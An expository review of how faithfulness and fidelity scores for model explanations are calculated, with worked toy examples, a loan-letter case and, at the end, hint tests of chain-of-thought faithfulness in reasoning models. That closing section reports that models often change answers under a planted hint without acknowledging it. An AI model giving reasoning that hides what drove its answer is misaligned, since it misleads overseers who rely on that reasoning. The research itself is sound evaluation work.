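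Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who explain an accurate model to learn about what it predicts. The model can be accurate and the explanation faithful even if the model doesn't reach its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes, so perfecting both wouldn't establish a cause. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs outside evidence. In the loan example, "approve if income is at least 50,000" describes the model perfectly, but it doesn't show that a higher income makes people repay.

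## What do scores called fidelity or faithfulness calculate?

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* collects more than twenty formulas from the research literature and groups them under one property, "faithfulness" or "fidelity". Some compare the model's outputs with predictions made from the explanation. Most of the others are perturbation tests. Researchers have used both names for both kinds, so readers can't tell a score's formula from its name.

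A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences easier to see. It has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, and calculates

$$f(a,b,c) = 3a + 2b + 0c$$

For the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 5. If 0 stands for a missing feature, removing *a* lowers the output by 3, removing *b* lowers it by 2, and removing *c* changes nothing. A correct feature attribution therefore gives the weights (3, 2, 0). Suppose an explanation gives (2, 3, 0) instead. Its weights add up to 5, the model's output, and its weight for *c* is correct, but it wrongly ranks *b* above *a*.

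### Average loss between a model and its surrogate

The oldest formula applies to surrogate models, which make predictions of their own. For a model *f*, a surrogate *g* and *n* inputs, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, g(x_i)\big)$$

where *L* is any penalty for a difference between two outputs. If *L* is 0 when two classifications match and 1 when they differ, subtracting the average from 1 gives Craven and Shavlik's percentage agreement. For numerical outputs, *L* is often the squared difference. The formula compares outputs and nothing else. It needs no replacement value, because nobody removes anything, but someone has to choose the inputs.

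The weights (2, 3, 0) become a surrogate when read as the formula 2*a* + 3*b*. Over the eight inputs in which every feature is 0 or 1, the surrogate is off by 1 for the four where exactly one of *a* and *b* is present, so the average squared loss is 0.5. But if *a* and *b* always had the same value in the data, the loss would be 0, for the same reason that an applicant's zone could stand in for income in the loan example. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, use a weaker condition called "local accuracy", which only requires the explanation to match the model at the one input it explains. The wrong weights meet this condition too, since both formulas give 5 at (1, 1, 1).

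Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, define fidelity as an explanation's "faithfulness degree". They report that studies of surrogates mainly measure it by the difference in predictive performance between the surrogate and the model. A small difference doesn't guarantee that the two make the same predictions, as Craven and Shavlik's promoter tree showed.

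### Removing the named features, or keeping only them

Since a list of weights or highlighted words makes no predictions of its own, perturbation tests run the model again on altered inputs.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of tests for language models, proposed two such scores as measures of faithfulness. They were evaluating rationales, which are passages that a model or tool picks out as the basis for a prediction. Let *S* be the set of features that the explanation names, $x_{\setminus S}$ the input without them, and $x_S$ the input with nothing else. The scores are

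$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S)$$

where *f* is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. If the named words mattered, deleting them should make the model much less confident, so high comprehensiveness is good. If they were enough for the prediction, keeping only them should leave the probability almost unchanged, so *low* sufficiency is good, despite the name. Both scores test the named reasons, but they do so by looking at what happens to the output.

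An attribution gives every feature a weight, so scoring it requires choosing how many of the top features to treat as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues use the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same data. They also offer a version that averages scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. In this version, LIME's weights scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency on film reviews, while random weights scored 0.058 and 0.330. The random scores are a useful baseline because removing half the words from a review will usually affect the prediction, whichever words they are.

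In the three-feature example, the wrong explanation ranks *b* first and the correct one ranks *a* first. Removing *b* lowers the output by 2, while removing *a* lowers it by 3. Keeping only *b* lowers the output by 3, while keeping only *a* lowers it by 2. Both scores are therefore better for the correct explanation when one feature counts as named. When two features count, the scores are the same for both explanations, because both name *a* and *b*. Removing those two lowers the output by 5, and keeping only those two doesn't lower it. The scores also depend on the ranking of the weights but not on their size, so (300, 2, 0) would score as well as (3, 2, 0).

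Other papers use the same names for different calculations. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) replaces the drop in probability with a 0 or 1 for whether the predicted class changes. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 then has no effect on the score if the predicted class stays the same. Its sufficiency is 1 when the named features preserve the prediction, so 0 is the worst possible result, whereas for DeYoung and colleagues 0 means that the named features were enough. Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency, described earlier, compares the model's predictions for different cases without altering any inputs.

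### Correlating weights with changes in the output

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the weights only to choose features. A correlation takes account of the weights themselves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, remove features, record how far the probability of the predicted class drops, and correlate the drops with the weights. With $e_i$ for the weight of feature *i*, and the features removed one at a time, the formula is

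$$\operatorname*{corr}_{i}\big(e_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the property faithfulness, and *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the score "faithfulness estimate". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also use the word "fidelity". Their models describe each input by a few learned concepts, such as the diagonal strokes in a handwritten digit, and fidelity is how well those concepts preserve the relevant information in the input, not how an explanation relates to a model.

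Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, remove groups of *k* features and correlate the drop with the total weight of each group:

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=k}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} e_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

This is faithfulness correlation, which is the same calculation as the one above when *k* is 1. When a model has many features, there are too many groups to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues use a random sample and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

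In the example, the weights are 2, 3 and 0, and removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 3, 2 and 0. The correlation between the weights and the drops is about 0.79, and it is the same when features are removed in pairs. The score is high even though the explanation swaps the weights of the only two features that matter, because both lists put *c* far below the others. The correct weights score 1, but so would (30, 20, 0), because multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change a correlation. A user who took those weights as predictions would expect removing *a* to lower the output by 30 instead of 3.

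### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far such predictions are from the actual changes. Their score is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}e - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *I* is a random perturbation that lists the amount to subtract from each feature, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such perturbations. The term $I^{\top}e$ multiplies each amount by that feature's weight and adds up the results, giving the change in the model's output that the explanation implies. The remaining terms give the actual change. Lower scores are better, and 0 means that the explanation predicted every change exactly.

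When features are removed one at a time, the wrong explanation implies drops of 2, 3 and 0, while the actual drops are 3, 2 and 0. The squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, so the infidelity, which is their mean, is about 0.67. The inflated weights (30, 20, 0), which had a perfect correlation, have an infidelity of 351.

The result depends heavily on the choice of *I*. One option Yeh and colleagues list is to move every feature to the baseline at once. The wrong explanation then implies a drop of 5, the output does drop by 5, and infidelity is 0. They show that, for this perturbation, an explanation has the lowest possible infidelity exactly when it satisfies completeness, which means that its contributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. An explanation can satisfy completeness and still attribute that difference to the wrong features.

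Yeh and colleagues also prove that several existing attribution methods minimize infidelity, each for a different perturbation. If *I* removes single features, the best method is occlusion, which measures the effect of those removals. If *I* makes a tiny change to one feature, the best explanation approaches the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Choosing random groups of features in a particular way leads to Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. So a comparison of methods by infidelity may favour whichever method was designed around a similar perturbation.

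The table applies the scores to the two explanations, with 0 as the replacement value wherever a score needs one.

| Score | Better if | Wrong weights (2, 3, 0) | Correct weights (3, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared loss, eight inputs | Low | 0.5 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | High | 2 | 3 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | High | 5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency, top feature | Low | 3 | 2 |
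| Sufficiency, top two | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Faithfulness correlation, single features | High | 0.79 | 1 |
| Infidelity, single features | Low | 0.67 | 0 |
| Infidelity, all features at once | Low | 0 | 0 |

The last few scores are more closely related than their names suggest, because much the same calculation has appeared as a measure of sensitivity, fidelity and faithfulness. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues published a correlation between the total weight of a group of features and the drop in output when those features become 0. They named the underlying condition "sensitivity-n". Yeh and colleagues discussed this correlation as a measure of fidelity, then replaced it with a squared error, partly because a correlation is harder to optimize. Bhatt and colleagues write that faithfulness "has been defined in" the paper by Yeh and colleagues, but their own formula is a correlation again.

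Later papers also mix the two terms. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* lists faithfulness correlation among measures of fidelity. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes fidelity, "also referred to as faithfulness", as the agreement between a model and its surrogate. But it then gives a formula for infidelity, which works on any list of weights, whether or not a surrogate produced them.

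### Fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus for graphs

For a graph neural network, an explanation is usually a small part of the graph, such as a few atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them. The survey by Yuan and colleagues mentioned earlier, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), defines two scores for such explanations. In terms of probabilities, they are

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{\,1-m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

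$$\text{Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{\,m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

*N* is the number of graphs, $G_i$ is one of them, and $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ is the probability of the class the model predicted for it. The mask $m_i$ marks the parts of the graph that are important according to the explanation. Fidelity-plus removes those parts, and fidelity-minus keeps only them. Apart from the averaging over graphs, these are the formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A good explanation has a high fidelity-plus and a low fidelity-minus. Another version of each score uses accuracy instead of probability, so only a changed classification affects the score.

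*PowerGraph* (2024), a set of test problems about failures in electricity grids, calculates fidelity-plus in a section headed "Faithfulness metric". Its explanations are the power lines that tripped during a failure. The paper leaves out fidelity-minus because a handful of tripped lines alone isn't a power grid, and a model trained on grids can't make meaningful predictions about it. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) objects to both scores on similar grounds, because both assume that the model can make accurate predictions from a cut-down graph, even one with only two edges. *F-Fidelity* (2024) offers a revised score with fidelity in its name as a way of "measuring explanation faithfulness".

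Removing part of a graph can also mean more than one thing. Deleting a node changes the structure around it, so *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) leaves the nodes in place and sets their features to zero. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, found a similar ambiguity in removing links. Graph neural networks pass messages along links, and one can either delete a link or keep it and suppress its message.

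Suppose a node takes the average of the messages from its three neighbours, which are 3, 3 and 6, so its value is 4. Deleting the first two links leaves only the third neighbour and raises the value to 6. Setting the first two messages to zero instead lowers the value to 2, because the node still divides by three. In a network that adds messages up without averaging or reweighting them, the two interventions always give the same result.

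Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking of links using deletion and another using silencing, then calculated the fidelity of each ranking under both interventions. In nine of the 11 reported combinations of data set and network type where the interventions could differ, each ranking scored higher under the intervention that had produced it. They don't say either intervention is the right one. They conclude that fidelity isn't a property of a ranking alone, and they ask researchers to state which intervention they used, which output they measured and what they removed.

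### What stands in for a missing feature?

The same difficulty affects tables and images. DeYoung and colleagues can delete words from a sentence, but a lender's model requires a number for an applicant's length of residence, even when that feature is meant to be removed. Zero years is a real value, and probably an unfavourable one. The average among applicants is less extreme, but substituting it has almost no effect for an applicant who is already near the average.

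Bhatt and colleagues mention several choices for the replacement, including a baseline input for which the model's output is close to zero, the mean of the training data, and a baseline learned with a generative model. Yeh and colleagues also allow random noise around a baseline, or several baselines at once. For images, they suggest removing square patches, since a single missing pixel can largely be inferred from the pixels around it.

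The choice of replacement value can reverse which explanation scores higher. In the three-feature example, if the replacement for *a* is 0.5 instead of 0 and the other two stay at 0, removing *a* lowers the output by only 1.5, while removing *b* still lowers it by 2. The weights (2, 3, 0), which were the wrong explanation before, now score better than (3, 2, 0) on both measures. Because they rank *b* first, their comprehensiveness for the top feature is 2, against 1.5 for (3, 2, 0), and their faithfulness correlation is above 0.99, against 0.84.

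The weights (3, 2, 0) still have the better infidelity score, 0 against about 0.42 for (2, 3, 0), because the formula multiplies each weight by the amount of the change. Halving the change to *a* therefore also halves the drop that the explanation implies for *a*. The weights (3, 2, 0) correctly give each feature's effect *per unit*, but *b* accounts for more of the difference between this input and the new baseline. Whether an explanation that ranks *b* first is accurate depends on which of these its weights are meant to show.

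### How the formulas group together

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* sorts formulas by the kind of error they are supposed to detect. A false positive here is a feature that the explanation calls important although the model doesn't rely on it. A false negative is one that the model relies on and the explanation leaves out. The formulas described above fall into these groups:

- **Approximation:** average loss and infidelity.
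- **No false positives:** comprehensiveness and the faithfulness estimate.
- **No false negatives:** sufficiency.
- **Both:** faithfulness correlation.

The paper defines the single property behind all these groups as capturing the model's "true underlying decision-making process", but nearly all the calculations described here use only the model's outputs. One exception is when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola score their own models, because they remove a concept by setting its coefficient inside the model to zero.

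Infidelity is hard to classify. It belongs with measures of approximation if one treats the weights as a linear surrogate and infidelity as that surrogate's average error. Shanklin and colleagues instead group it with faithfulness correlation, among scores of whether weights predict or track changes in the output. They place comprehensiveness among the scores that disturb the named features, and sufficiency among those that keep the named features or disturb the rest. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, likewise has a single entry for infidelity, faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate. Grouping these three scores together seems more useful for feature attributions, because they all compare weights with the effects of a perturbation and differ mainly in whether they square the errors or calculate a correlation.

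The labels for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are also open to question. An explanation that includes all three features of the example has the highest possible comprehensiveness, 5, even though *c* is a false positive. Including *c* lowers the score only if the number of included features is fixed, because *c* then takes the place of a feature that matters. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as checking whether the explanation selected all the features needed for the prediction, which is a test for false negatives.

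A model that outputs the larger of *a* and *b* supports their description. When *a* and *b* are both 1, an explanation that names only *a* has perfect sufficiency, because *a* alone keeps the output at 1. Its comprehensiveness is 0, because *b* keeps the output at 1 when *a* is removed. Here comprehensiveness shows that the explanation is missing a feature and sufficiency doesn't, even though sufficiency is the score classified under "no false negatives".

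## Do different scores agree about the same explanation?

These scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Using one word for all of them would not remove the disagreement, because each would still calculate something different.

Shanklin and colleagues construct an example with four features and a model whose output is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The features also interact, so keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves an output of 1, and keeping only 2 and 3 leaves 7. Each explanation gives every feature a weight, and the two features with the highest weights count as named.

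| Weights | Named features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score ranks a different explanation first. The weights (12, 3, 2, 1) give the exact effect of removing each feature, yet they come last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Nothing in the example is noisy or estimated, so more careful measurement wouldn't make the scores agree.

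### Testing whether scores are consistent

An example built to make scores disagree doesn't show how often they disagree on real models. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, looked for disagreement on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They made heatmaps for 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and, for comparison, an edge detector, which traces outlines in the photograph without using the network. They called what they wanted to measure "fidelity", although one of the scores they tested was Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's "faithfulness".

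Tomsett and colleagues also tested the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which replaces pixels one after another in order of their weights and averages the fall in the network's confidence. With a good heatmap, confidence should fall quickly when the highest-weighted pixels are replaced first and slowly when the lowest-weighted are. The two versions ranked the methods in opposite orders. The edge detector scored best when the lowest-weighted pixels were replaced first, even though its heatmaps had nothing to do with the network. They suggest this is because an edge detector gives low weights to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

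The scores also depended on the replacement colour. When the highest-weighted pixels were replaced first, the gradient × input method scored best with the average colour, and SHAP scored best with a random colour. Across individual images, AOPC scores calculated with the two colours had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method. The correlation between AOPC and faithfulness was only 0 to 0.34.

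Rankings also changed from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a score ranks the methods identically for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Values in the study ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, so a method's average score was a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for a particular image. The study covered one network and one task, and Tomsett and colleagues present it only as evidence that scores can be unreliable.

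Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned this kind of check into a general procedure. They disturb either the image or the network's weights. If the disturbance is slight and leaves the prediction unchanged, a score should stay about the same and rank the attribution methods as before. If the disturbance is severe and changes the prediction, the score should get worse. They average four measurements of this behaviour into a result between 0 and 1.

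Hedström and colleagues applied the procedure to ten scores, only two of which measure faithfulness. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, pixel-flipping, a close relative of AOPC, had the highest result of the ten, 0.698, and faithfulness correlation had the lowest, 0.480. After slight disturbances, faithfulness correlation gave an attribution method the same rank as before only about a third of the time, which is no better than ranking the three methods at random. They also built a dummy score that returns the same numbers whatever the explanation. It gets the maximum for steadiness and zero for sensitivity, so its result is 0.5, slightly above that of faithfulness correlation.

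Hedström and colleagues found that scores in the same category respond similarly to disturbances. This is compatible with Tomsett and colleagues' findings, because two scores can respond similarly while ranking explanations in opposite orders. In Hedström and colleagues' opening example, which uses images of digits, one faithfulness score ranks an attribution method first of three and another ranks it last.

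### Scoring explanations that should be perfect

Both studies tested whether a score gives consistent results (reliability). They couldn't test whether it measures what it is supposed to measure (validity), because nobody knew the true explanations. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to solve this problem by scoring explanations of decision trees, assuming those explanations were exact.

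They used two synthetic collections, each with 52,000 images of 128 by 128 pixels. The images show circles, squares and crosses of random size and position, on a black background in one collection and on photographs of textures in the other. Each image's label is a number calculated from how many of each shape it contains. For each collection, they trained a tree on 50,000 images to predict this number from the pixels, then scored its explanations for the other 2,000. The trees missed the correct number by about 0.26 on average, on a scale from roughly −0.92 to 0.92, but this doesn't affect the test, which concerns only the explanations.

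A decision tree reaches its prediction by checking one pixel at a time along a path from its root to a leaf. The explanation gives a weight to each pixel on that path and 0 to all the others. The weight is the "impurity" at that step, meaning how mixed the labels were among the training images that reached it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reasoned that these explanations were perfect, so any score that rated them less than perfect must be wrong.

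| Score | Expected value | Average, black background | Average, textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Region perturbation is AOPC applied to patches of pixels instead of single pixels. None of the averages reached the expected value, and results varied widely between images. Even on the black background, infidelity ranged from 0 to 481. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In their abstract, they report that the best result was 30% away from the value for a perfect explanation, but the best result in their table is 0.7866, about 21% away.

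### Are the explanations exact?

The explanation uses the path the tree actually took, so it is right about which pixels the tree checked, but its weights are harder to defend. Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether an applicant owns a home, then approves owners with high incomes and non-owners with high savings. If an applicant owns a home and has both a high income and high savings, the tree approves the application after checking only home ownership and income.

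If every combination of answers is equally common, the outcomes are equally mixed at both steps, so home ownership and income get equal weights and savings gets 0. But without the home, this applicant would still qualify through savings, whereas a low income would lead to a refusal. The faithfulness estimate, which correlates the weights with the effects of changing each factor, is only 0.5. The explanation lists everything the tree checked, but it scores poorly because its weights are based on impurity rather than on those effects.

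So the low correlations in the experiment could mean that the scores are faulty, or that impurity is the wrong quantity to compare with changes in the output. The infidelity results suggest that the problem is the weights. A tree of this kind predicts averages of training labels, so no alteration could change its output by more than about 1.83. An explanation that gave every pixel a weight of 0 would imply no change, so its infidelity could not exceed 1.83², or about 3.4. That is lower than the 5.99 that the supposedly perfect explanations averaged on the black background, and far lower than 86 million. Most of the error must therefore come from the changes that the weights imply.

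The expected value for region perturbation is also doubtful. For an explanation to score 1, the tree's output would have to fall by an average of 1 as the patches change, which is impossible if its prediction for the image is already near the bottom of the scale. A correct explanation would score well below 1 on such an image.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, had used decision trees more modestly. They treated the features on a tree's path to its prediction as the true set, without assigning them weights. They measured how many of those features a LIME or SHAP explanation includes, and how many of the explanation's top features are on the path. In one of their examples, a tree predicts diabetes after checking a patient's glucose level and number of pregnancies, so a good explanation should name those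 two. Velmurugan and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to complex models, and Tomsett and colleagues had already found, in early experiments with known answers, that their own results didn't carry over.

### Images unlike the training data

Two of the four scores fell sharply on textured backgrounds, and infidelity became enormous. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to altered images that are unlike anything in the training data. Perturbation tests often black out some of an image's pixels. The result looks like another ordinary image from the collection if the background is already black, but blacking out part of a photograph of fabric or gravel leaves a patch of a kind absent from the tree's training images. The tree's output for such an image may reveal little about how it handles normal ones.

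This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the two tests differed in more than how familiar the altered images were. Each collection had its own tree, and blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing. Region perturbation also rose slightly on the textured images, although the paper describes all four results as significantly poorer.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out another problem with classifiers that have a catch-all class for images that fit no other class. If an image belongs to that class, its altered versions will usually stay there, because they don't fit the other classes either. Removing pixels then has little effect on the output, whichever pixels the model relies on. The researchers consider this a serious problem in medicine, where many models choose between only two or three classes.

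### Newer tests

Miró-Nicolau has since changed the definition of the right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, written with different colleagues in 2026, defines the true importance of a part of the input as how much the model's output changes when that part is removed. The data are synthetic so that researchers can cleanly remove a part, such as the wings of a computer-drawn bird. In the loan example, home ownership had the same importance as income under the 2024 definition. Under the 2026 definition its importance is 0, because changing it alone doesn't affect the decision. Both answers are correct, but the first is about what the tree checked and the second is about what affected the decision.

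Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test six scores without needing a known correct explanation. They damage an explanation by a known amount and check whether each score gets worse. Across 13 real and 9 synthetic data sets, the infidelity score failed to detect that an explanation's values had been shuffled. Complexity and sparseness, two scores that reward simple explanations, rated the damaged explanation above the intact one. This is less surprising, because an explanation can become simpler as it becomes less accurate.

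Their own score measures how closely the sum of the effects an explanation reports for each feature matches the model's predictions for new cases. They call this fidelity and use "faithfulness" for perturbation tests. No single explanation method scored best on all the data. Partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction for each value of a feature, slightly outperformed SHAP when the features were independent. SHAP did best on real data, where features tend to be related.

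Other recent papers adjust existing scores or limit what they claim for them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that perturbation tests on language models can be unfair to some attribution methods because they remove more information for one method than for another. It corrects for the amount of information each method is expected to lose. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates image attribution methods with two kinds of alteration and measures how much the choice between them affects the scores. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) studies tumour images and treats perturbation scores as complementary evidence, since the replacement value, the shape of the regions and the order of removal can affect the scores.

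*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several scores and reporting where they disagree. This would stop researchers from publishing only their most favorable score, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do when the scores conflict.

### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues try to say what would justify choosing one score over another. They begin by writing the scores in a common form:

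$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, *x* is the case it explains and *s* is the model's numerical output. Anyone who designs a score has to make three choices:

- **Comparisons (ν):** which altered inputs to compare with the original. Each comparison is an ω.
- **Assessment (ℓ):** what counts as a good result for the explanation in each comparison.
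- **Aggregation (𝒜):** how to combine the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness and AOPC both measure how far the output drops when features are removed. Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, while AOPC averages many, removing more features each time. Infidelity also takes an average, while faithfulness correlation uses a correlation. Shanklin and colleagues' versions of eight published scores, mentioned earlier, all take this form, and each ranks explanations exactly as the original score does.

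Shanklin and colleagues then consider three reasons the scores might disagree. Researchers might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. The paper argues for the second. All eight scores test a claim about the model against the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. Error can't explain the disagreement, because the scores define different quantities. The details can differ because a list of highlighted words, for example, could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it.

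The four-feature example supports this, since its scores disagree even though every calculation is exact. But the common form covers only scores calculated from a model's outputs, so it couldn't have revealed a dispute over whether the internal process matters. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that a rival idea of faithfulness might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and they limit their conclusion to feature attributions and selected passages or features. The argument is convincing within those limits, but it doesn't show that people who study a network's internals mean the same thing by "faithfulness" as people who delete words from its input.

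### Choosing a score for loan refusals

Shanklin and colleagues propose three kinds of grounds for these choices. Explanatory grounds concern the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain. Institutional grounds come from the rules about what the explanation must disclose, and normative grounds come from the purposes that disclosure serves.

They apply these to US lenders' refusal letters. Their test case is a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo published in 2022. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then uses Baseline Shapley, the attribution method described earlier, to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved profile's score among the factors. The letter names the factors with the largest shares.

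Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks letters with the same number of reasons in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. A bank that adopts the procedure therefore also adopts a particular measure of faithfulness, possibly without considering others.

This measure depends partly on which approved profile the refused applicant is compared with. Suppose the applicant has lived at the same address for three years, like most applicants who only just qualify, while those with excellent records have typically stayed for twelve. Length of residence can't be a reason for the refusal if the comparison is with someone who only just qualified, because the applicant loses nothing for it, but it could be the main reason if the comparison is with someone who has an excellent record.

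Shanklin and colleagues find that all three kinds of grounds favour a profile tied to the standard for approval. The letter explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving the loan. The official commentary accepts a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but this institutional argument is weaker than the other two because the commentary equally accepts a comparison with the average of *all* applicants. The letters are also meant to show people where they fell short, which a profile close to the threshold does best. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a profile, but their example uses a favourable one, set at the 75th percentile of each input.

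The other choice is how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit do the most damage together, but each gets only half of the blame and neither appears in the letter. The bank's procedure has an explanatory reason behind it, since dividing the blame avoids counting the same effect twice. The regulation doesn't settle whether the blame should be divided.

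Here the procedure conflicts with the purposes of the letter. The letter gives the applicant no reason to check the record of heavy credit use, although if that record was a mistake, correcting it would have improved the score more than correcting either factor in the letter. Yet ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any blame. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both situations, but they conclude that a lender who divides the blame has to explain why that suits the letter's purposes.

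A shared term could therefore name the general requirement that an explanation's claims about a model be true. Readers would still need to know which claim someone tested, on which altered inputs, and how they combined the results. In the four-feature example, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the three explanations in three different orders, whether we call them measures of fidelity or of faithfulness. Their disagreement doesn't favor either word, but it is a reason to publish the claim tested, the altered inputs and the method of combining results alongside any score described by either word.

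## What does faithfulness mean in research on language models?

Researchers who study language models usually cite Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They measure it differently for different kinds of explanation. For written explanations, a common score is how often the text mentions something that changed the model's answer. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour, and its score is how much of the model's performance remains when they disable everything else.

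### Placing a hint in the prompt

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues published a test of whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with the question of whether 3! (1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6. Asked this alone, a model multiplies and answers 6. The experimenter then asks again and adds that the suggested answer is 3. If the model now writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3, the suggestion changed the answer, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the suggestion.

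*CRoS* (2026) looks only at questions on which the model drops its correct answer for the wrong one in a hint, and its score is the fraction of those chains of thought that acknowledge the hint's influence. If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 in this way and 78 of the 200 chains of thought acknowledge it, the score is 39%. The other 800 chains of thought don't count, however misleading they may be. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, because a model choosing among a few options could land on the hinted one by guessing.

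Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, according to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026). DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young tested how much such a figure depends on how acknowledgment is judged. Three automatic judges classified the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 reasoning models. The first judge searched for fixed phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then passed any text without a match to a panel of three language models. The third was a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

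| Judge | All 12 models | DeepSeek-R1 | Hints that appeal to someone's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 74.4% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Phrase search and panel | 82.6% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 53.9% |

The judges differ most over texts that mention a hint without treating it as a reason. For example, a chain of thought might note that a professor favours A, work through the problem, and settle on A. For such hints, the panel's method classified 883 texts as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The 39% from 2025 isn't strictly comparable with any of these figures because the prompts and the model version also differed.

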